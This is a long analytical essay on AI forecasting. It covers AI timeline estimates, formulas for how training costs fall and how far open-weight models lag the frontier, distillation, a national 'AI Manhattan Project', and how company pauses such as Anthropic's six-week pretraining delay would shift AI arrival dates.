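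The brothers' resources had hardly changed in those 28 months, but in the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and learned that the figures they had relied on were wrong. Wilbur had treated a setback he couldn't yet explain as evidence about the whole problem. He also gave a date for mankind in general, though that date depended largely on what he and his brother did next.

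American forecasts also put the first Soviet atomic bomb too late. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed that the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the good uranium ore. By the late 1940s the official estimate gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated the official estimate on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

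The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe made a much better forecast. In 1946 they wrote that any of several "determined" nations could build a bomb in about five years. Unlike Groves, they took the actor's motivation into account. Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. It used forced labour, mined poor ore when it couldn't get better, and had detailed information from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

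Wishful thinking may also have contributed to the error, since most Americans would have preferred a late date, but the evidence for this is thin. During the war, Allied scientists had feared a German bomb just as much, yet they had thought it much closer than it was. Groves's mistaken beliefs about ore and industry are enough to explain most of his error.

### Dates for advanced AI

Heads of AI companies mostly give earlier dates than independent forecasters, who mostly give earlier dates than the researchers who answer academic surveys. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, collects many of the estimates in this table.

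| Forecaster | Capability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (January 2025) | Smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind (January 2025) | Artificial general intelligence | Probably 2028 to 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, independent forecaster (2026) | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
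| Toby Ord (2026) | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI (2025) | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI researchers in a large survey (2023) | Every task done better and more cheaply than by human workers | Median 2047 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the survey's definition covers physical work, while Kokotajlo's and Erdil's don't. The survey is also three years old, and models have improved so much since then that the same researchers would probably give earlier dates now. Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. The median was 2116 for a question about when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

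Single dates also exaggerate the disagreement. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that such a system will exist by then. His 80 percent range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, and Erdil's median falls inside it. Ord's range runs from 3 years to 100.

Better information explains part of the gap, since company heads see new models before the public does. In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasoned far better than its predecessors, the company's head, Sam Altman, said it was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. At about the same time, Hassabis shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" to three to five years. But companies usually release their models or publish results within months, so seeing them early can hardly justify a difference of ten or twenty years.

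Company heads are also better placed than survey respondents to judge how much money a company like theirs can raise. Amodei said that the AI he expected would need "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)", and his early date may partly reflect real resources. But he was also predicting how long his own company's project would take, and the planning fallacy is most likely when people predict their own projects.

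Commercial interest is an obvious alternative explanation, since a company that seems close to a revolutionary product can more easily attract investors and staff. But some people's forecasts don't match their interests. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares, and he still gives an early date. Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work, and gives one of the latest dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most users have little to gain from either answer, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. A commercial motive may have more effect on how company heads express their views, for instance by leading them to name a year without a probability.

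People who already expect advanced AI soon are also more likely to found or join a company trying to build it. Shane Legg was predicting human-level AI for around 2028 before he helped found DeepMind in 2010, and in 2023 he still gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028. He can't have got that date from the company's results or invented it to support the share price. Kokotajlo also published a scenario of rapid progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. This selection would make company heads' predicted dates early even if they were all honest and had no special knowledge.

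Selection probably explains most of the long-standing gap, and better information explains some of the sudden changes. The effect of commercial interest is harder to measure, because a sincere believer and a salesman may give the same date. These biases don't show that the early dates are wrong. Outsiders' estimates have moved a long way towards those of insiders since 2020, which suggests that the insiders had some basis for their dates, even though they were selected for optimism.

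In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 dated predictions of AI, going back to the 1950s, to test an older suspicion that forecasters put AI within their own lifetimes because they hoped to see it. Where they knew a forecaster's age, they compared the predicted year with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If forecasters had chosen dates out of hope, many of the dates should have fallen just before that year, but only 22 percent fell within five years of it on either side. More than a third of all the predictions put AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. The test would reveal little about forecasts for 2030, because almost everyone making them can expect to live until then.

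### Asking for more than one date

A simple check is to ask a forecaster for several conditional forecasts that vary the budget but keep the capability and the probability fixed. For example, in what year would there be an even chance of an AI that can do any remote job if the best-funded company spent $10 billion, $100 billion, or $1 trillion a year on it?

A forecaster who has thought about the work should give earlier dates for larger budgets, with each increase eventually saving less time, as the planners of the 1976 fusion programme did. A forecaster who answers 2032 at every budget may think the technology depends on an idea that more money wouldn't produce any sooner, and should be able to say roughly what is missing. If they can't, the date probably didn't come from an analysis of the work.

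It also helps to keep the resources and motivation fixed and change the actor. Someone could have asked Groves in 1945 how long Britain would need to build an atomic bomb if it had the ore, factories, scientists and sense of urgency that he attributed to the Soviet Union. If he had said eight years for Britain and 20 for the Soviet Union, he would have had to explain the extra 12 years by something other than those factors.

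## When an AI capability becomes affordable to different actors

Once one company has trained an AI model, the cost of training an equally good one falls quickly, so we can fairly easily estimate how long an actor with a smaller budget must wait to afford the same capability. For the companies just behind the leaders, though, this estimate is several times too long, largely because they don't have to pay for everything the leaders paid for.

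### Why the same model gets cheaper

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, which gradually adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The same result gets cheaper because chip makers sell more calculations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer of them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed every nine months, as measured by reaching 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Together, these two rates cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

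Actual costs fell at a similar pace. Training a model to that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of about threefold a year.

These figures all predate 2023, and most are about recognising images. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a newer but rougher comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142. In May, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched that score with about an eighth of the training computation, and its December model scored 146 with almost the same amount as the May one. DeepSeek was probably the more economical company all along, so this doesn't mean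 that costs fell eightfold in three months. The examples below use a threefold yearly fall, which is close to the older measurements, and a tenfold fall as a deliberately fast alternative.

How much computing power better algorithms save also depends on the capability. AI researcher Paul Christiano compared a chess program that won a world computer championship in 1995 with later ones. Modern software would have let the winner use about 50 times less computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a thousandfold. But software seems far more important for matching the best programs of 2015, because the old programs can't play that well on any realistic amount of hardware.

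### From budgets to years

Suppose a capability costs C₀ to train today and the cost falls at a steady rate g. After t years it costs:

C(t) = C₀e^(−gt)

An actor with budget B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which takes:

t = ln(C₀/B) / g

The lag between two actors is the time between one obtaining the capability and the other obtaining it. If their budgets are B₁ and B₂, the starting cost cancels out:

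lag = ln(B₁/B₂) / g

If the cost falls threefold a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. A company with a hundred times its rival's budget can then afford the capability 4.2 years earlier (ln 100 / ln 3). If the cost falls tenfold a year, the lead is 2 years. For a given g, the lead depends only on the ratio of the budgets, so it is the same for $10 billion and $100 million as for $1 million and $10,000.

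Budgets have also been growing. If the poorer actor's budget grows at rate b, the lag shrinks to ln(B₁/B₂) / (g + b), with both budgets measured on the day the richer actor gets the capability. If that budget doubles every year while the cost falls threefold, the lag is the same as if the budget stayed fixed and the cost fell sixfold every year. The table applies this to a capability that costs $1 billion today.

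| Budget today | Years to wait if cost falls threefold a year | If cost falls tenfold a year | If cost falls threefold and the budget doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 million | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| $10 million | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| $1 million | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

A growing budget helps only the actor that has it. If the leader doubles its spending every year while the follower's stays flat, a tenfold gap becomes twentyfold after a year, and the follower's lag in affording the leader's next capability rises from 2.1 years to 2.7.

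If costs fall at a steady rate, each tenfold increase in budget saves the same amount of time. A government that spent ten times as much would get a capability 2.1 years sooner if costs were falling threefold a year, but only one year sooner if they were falling tenfold. The faster costs fall, the less a strongly motivated actor gains by spending more, because a patient actor can soon buy the same capability for less.

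The formula makes the generous assumptions that both actors can buy the same chips at the same price and use the same methods, and that each spends its whole budget on a single model. It also leaves out the time needed to hire staff, build a data centre and run the training.

### Willingness to spend in Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used similar reasoning to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's draft report became known as the "biological anchors" model because it estimated the computation needed partly by comparison with living things. The lowest of its six estimates was 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest was 10⁴¹, the total for all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Two others were about 10³³.

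A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, and that the price of an operation would halve about every two and a half years. Cotra also forecast that somebody would be willing to pay $1 billion for a single training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years up to a ceiling of about 1 percent of national GDP. In the model, transformative AI would arrive when the falling cost met the rising willingness to pay. The median date, weighted across all six estimates, was 2052.

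In a simplified version of the forecast, a training run needs 10³³ operations and costs fall at Cotra's rates, which puts the price at about $600 trillion in 2025. If spending starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years, the run becomes affordable around 2040. If nobody ever spends more than $1 billion, it doesn't become affordable until 2049. The assumed growth in spending therefore brings the date forward by about nine years, with the same physics and algorithms in both cases.

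Cotra's assumption that spending on one model would reach a billion dollars by 2025 was bold in 2020, when GPT-3's $4.6 million was a lot, but it held up well. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the 2025 price implied by Cotra's assumptions, this would have cost about $1.25 billion.

Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes American construction of AI data centres as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks, with single sites soon to cost tens of billions of dollars each. A data centre can train many models and also serve customers, so its price isn't directly comparable to the cost of one training run. Still, companies now look likely to spend $10 billion on a run sooner than in Cotra's schedule, which reaches that figure in about 2032.

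Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that a steady fall in cost can't represent the arrival of a new method. A similar calculation for Go would suggest that the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of a decade later, with perhaps 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which he thought absurd. The same objection limits the lag formula, because C₀ is meaningful once somebody has built the capability, but before then, building it with today's knowledge may cost more than anyone has.

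### Wider access and a moving leader

Poorer actors may never catch up with richer ones, although the table of waiting times might suggest that everyone eventually does. Pilz and his co-authors explain why with two effects adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance over time, which helps rich actors as well as poor ones.

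The example of the $1 billion capability shows both effects. After 4.2 years, a laboratory with $10 million can afford it. By then, an actor that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The laboratory has the capability it wanted but is as many years behind the leader as before. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the same pattern for customers, whose tasks become much cheaper once an open model can do them, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

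An actor's distance from an AI capability depends on what the actor wants. An actor that needs only a particular, fixed capability can wait for its price to fall, even if others have moved on to more advanced ones, whereas one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals has to keep paying for as long as they do.

The leader's advantage disappears when there is little room left to improve at a task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest company can't do much better than a student. But in direct competition, even a slight lead may be worth a great deal. For example, a trading firm with a slightly better model than its rivals may take most of the profit.

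Pilz and colleagues expected the real gap to be wider than in their basic model, because large investors had been raising their spending faster than everyone else and could keep their discoveries secret. But they pointed out that a leader can release its AI model's parameters, which spares everyone else the cost of training.

### How long the lags are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, provide a test of the formula because their release dates and scores are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight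 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Lags of this size have occurred before. Measured the same way, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, in which case the true lags are longer.

Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap, because it shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it can be quite different. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, less than six months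 later, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April, after more than eight months. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so it is hard to say whether Moonshot caught up in January or April.

Other measurements mostly give somewhat longer lags than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task that models can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. Two studies separately tested cyber skills: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

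The last column of the table gives the ratio of budgets that would produce each lag if the formula were right and costs fell by a factor of three each year.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months | Budget ratio implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index | 3 | 1.3 |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, general index | 6 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 | 1.4 |
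| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 2.1 to 2.5 |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. Someone planning around a particular skill should probably assume a longer lag than the general indexes show. It isn't clear whether the lags are growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the lag in AISI's cyber tests fell from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025.

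### The budgets are much further apart

If the formula worked, Moonshot would need about three quarters as much money as Anthropic has. The companies behind most open-weight models have far less than that. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If costs fall threefold each year, a tenfold difference in spending should produce a lag of 2.1 years. Yet Barry found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model made by Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was six or seven months behind on cyber.

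Comparing single models gives much the same result. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for closed models, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training computation as Kimi K2.5. The formula predicts a lag of 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 in less than six months. A faster fall in costs can't explain the difference, since a tenfold difference in budgets would produce a four-month lag only if costs fell a thousandfold a year.

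A more likely explanation is that following is cheaper than leading. If a follower can get the same result for 1/s of what it would have cost to work independently, the formula becomes:

lag = ln(B₁ / (s × B₂)) / g

If budgets differ tenfold and costs fall threefold each year, a four-month lag requires s to be about 7. This value also includes the formula's other errors, such as those from leaders spending more on a model than they need to, so it doesn't measure any one shortcut, but it roughly indicates how much the shortcuts would have to be worth in total.

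Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but its best open-weight model ranks about three months further behind. The relevant budget is what a company chooses to spend on a particular model, which depends on its motivation as well as its wealth. A company may also choose not to release its best work.

### What a follower can copy

Much of a leader's research reaches its rivals without payment, because researchers publish, talk to one another and change employers. Even a release that explains almost nothing can help rivals by proving that the thing is possible. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment likewise knew that a bomb could be built. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, knowing only a rough outline of its design. Their program scored about 80 on a measure where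 AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used perhaps half the computation. After OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies had their own within months, some with several times less training computation.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Leading companies can read open research too, and they often hire people away from smaller groups. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months for its own training run.

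If a full training run takes about three months, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is too short for Moonshot to have started one after seeing Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot was either already well into developing a model at that level or reached it by training an existing model further. So some of the lag comes from two companies working in parallel on similar ideas, and would exist even if neither ever saw the other's products.

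### Distillation

A follower can also use distillation, which means having the leader's stronger model answer many questions or demonstrate tasks, then training another model on the results. (Strictly, the term refers to training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible output, but most people now use it more loosely.) A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

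Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models. Reuters found that the practice had since spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

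Distillation can produce impressive results for a narrow skill. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a set of mathematics problems and one with 1.5 billion scored 84 percent, compared with 97 percent for R1. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 29 percent on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, where R1 scored 80 percent, and 34 percent on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72 percent.

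Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the saving is fivefold, a tenfold budget gap shrinks to twofold, and the formula gives a lag of about seven and a half months. That is already close to the cyber results, and a little help from copied methods would bring it down to four months.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

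Both sides have a stake in the answer, and no one has published a measurement that would settle it. The amount of data involved gives Washington's view some support. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could come to 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion to distil R1. But developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, to produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and distillation doesn't replace that. Calling distillation the "main reason" may therefore be too strong, even if it is the largest single shortcut.

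The borrowing goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This saves them money, but it can't bring them closer to the frontier, because those models are behind it.

Distillation has the same limit for the Chinese companies. A student model needs a teacher that already has the skill, so distillation can shorten a lag but can't by itself put the follower ahead. Leaders can also refuse to sell access to their best models, or sell it only to customers they trust, which leaves the follower to learn from models that may be months older. Even with distillation, a follower that is short of chips needs many of them to train and run its model. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

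### Training, running and being first

Some of the confusion about what AI costs comes from treating three costs as one: the final training run, developing a capability first, and matching it later. A company that publishes the cost of training a model usually means only the final training run. Being first costs much more because it includes the experiments, the failed attempts and the staff who worked out what to do. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so even followers have to do a lot of their own research.

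Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on the final run. A follower who learns from the leader's results might need only $300 million, with $200 million for experiments and $100 million for the same final run. If the follower has $100 million, it needs costs to fall threefold, which takes one year at the slower rate. Without the leader's results, it would need a tenfold fall, which takes 2.1 years. Newspapers would probably report the cost as $100 million, which is a poor guide to either delay.

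Running a finished model is a separate expense from training it, and for a single user it can be far smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models of a year earlier or less. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. In October, Epoch AI's researchers got GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. That was the price of using the model, and it didn't depend on what Z.ai had paid to train it.

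Running a model on a large scale is expensive. A state that wants thousands of copies working day and night needs a data centre, even if it got the model for free. The budget ratio matters again, but now it determines how much of the capability each actor can use rather than when each actor gets it.

An actor that only wants to use a capability can train a model itself or wait for someone else to release one, and its distance is whichever takes less time. For nearly everyone, waiting is far quicker. If training costs fell threefold a year, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about four years before it could afford to train an equivalent model without help, but it can download something nearly as good within months. Its wait therefore depends mainly on how much companies like Moonshot and Amazon want to give their models away.

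The availability of open models can change quickly. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed while releasing others. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones, and by April 2026 it was reportedly planning to release open versions "eventually". If every company with a strong model stopped releasing its weights, the largest companies would barely be affected, but smaller actors that wanted their own copy would have to wait years instead of months, or steal one.

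## How far a decision to speed up or hold back moves AI dates

Followers mostly copy what the leaders have already built, so everyone's dates depend heavily on how fast the leading companies move. Those companies and their governments can choose to speed up or slow down. Since 2025, several groups have estimated how much such choices would change the arrival dates of better frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The estimates range from a few days to seven years. Much of the difference comes from which part of the work each choice affects.

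### A national AI project

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' AI chips and spend about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They concluded that the project could finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training did, and would come about two years ahead of the trend.

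The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo cost 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips bought with $244 billion a year over three years could perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They then projected the trend in American companies' purchases of AI hardware, which gave the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The two methods agree fairly well because American companies were already on course to spend about $230 billion a year on this hardware without any national project.

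The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. A power plant of over 3 gigawatts has usually taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho thought the government could avoid most of that wait, because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The Defense Production Act would let the government put its own orders first. The plants would cost only about $8 billion.

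Pooling the companies' chips would alone bring larger training runs forward by about a year, because the largest project would have four or five times as many chips. The rest of the estimated two-year gain presumably comes from using nearly all the chips for one run. That would be unusual, since AI companies normally use most of their computing power for experiments. Berg and Ho admit that such a big jump would require time for trial runs at intermediate sizes, and that their estimate ignores any rise in chip prices. A war over Taiwan might also prompt a national project while cutting off its chip supply. Their estimate is therefore a better guide to how much sooner the hardware could be ready than to how much sooner a correspondingly capable model would exist.

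### What a state could still add

Companies' spending plans have since made these sums look less impressive. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's filing to sell shares disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Three years of spending at Apollo's peak share would total $732 billion. Anthropic's commitments presumably run for longer than three years, but even spread evenly over ten, they would come to about three quarters as much per year as Berg and Ho's version of the Manhattan Project.

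A private company may also overtake their project in electricity use. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027.

A state could still force rivals to share. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used, so four times as much computing power doubles the speed. By that rule, merging the research of four equal companies would make it twice as fast as any of them alone, if the merger caused no delay. A state could also take chips away from customers. In Gan's scenario, a company uses half its computing power to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Moving the customers' share to capability research would speed up that research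 by almost 40 percent but destroy most of the company's income. Only a very strongly motivated state would accept that loss.

Pooling computing power may matter more for a country that is behind. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. But if American companies remain rivals, and the largest has between a fifth and a quarter of the American total, a Chinese project that pooled all of China's computing power would have about half as much as that company.

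### Slower growth in computing power

Companies could also slow down unintentionally if they run short of money, chips or electricity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the resulting delay using METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

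In their model the horizon depends on training computation and on the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power as well. Slower growth in computing power therefore holds back both, and the result is a simple proportion:

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast, so each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven.

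Harder tasks are delayed more, because more of their doublings come after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves after three doublings, a capability that needs five doublings arrives 14 months late, and one that needs ten arrives 49 months late.

Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown would delay AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

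A test of the model compared smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since the versions within each family use the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training computation at a fairly steady rate, as the model requires, but levelled off somewhat among the largest versions. If the levelling off is real, the delays get much longer, growing from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability.

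The weakest assumption is that only computing power limits research on algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, and halving the growth of computing power then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Including researchers makes little difference while staff numbers grow by 60 percent a year, as OpenAI's had, but it would matter a great deal if AI could do the researchers' work and a company could multiply its research staff by a hundred in a year. Their dates also depend on 2025 budgets, so the lengths of the delays are more useful than the predicted years.

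### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had deliberately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

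*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that when the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put the delay into its own model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both assessments could be right, because a six-week delay can take away much of a company's lead over its rivals and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous model.

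The modelled effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep testing ideas while the big run waits, so the run begins with better methods than it would have had in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". The supply of chips may also grow. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17 percent more.

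Gan's equations show that growing computing power would shrink the effect of even a complete stop. In the scenario, a company at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work. Computing power doubles every six months, so under the square-root rule the company's capacity for research doubles every 12. Suppose it halts all capability research for s months at the start and then goes back to using its usual share of computing power. The total time T, in months, comes from:

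2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12) − 1

| Complete stop at the start | Delay at the end |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 3 months | 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months |

The company makes up more than half the lost time because it skips the months when it had the fewest chips. A stop just before the end would delay the result by almost the full length of the stop. These figures come from a different model than the AI Futures Project's, so the difference between two weeks and two days shows only roughly how much continued research matters.

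The company can also choose not to catch up. Gan points out that after a year's stop, it could follow its original schedule one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The stop then delays every capability by the full year, and the spare chips can go to safety research.

Another of Anthropic's commitments may matter more than the six weeks. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days, or by 126 days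 with a 60-day wait. Both of these delays are longer than the wait, probably because each late model also delays work on its successor. They are still no more than a few months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

### What a joint delay would change

When one company waits, another may reach the same capability first. Suppose three companies would reach it in 20, 21 and 23 months. If only the leader delays by three months, the first arrival moves from month 20 to month 21. If all three delay by three months, it moves to month 23.

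Companies that pause at different times delay AI less than companies that pause together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause training several months before Anthropic's delay. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

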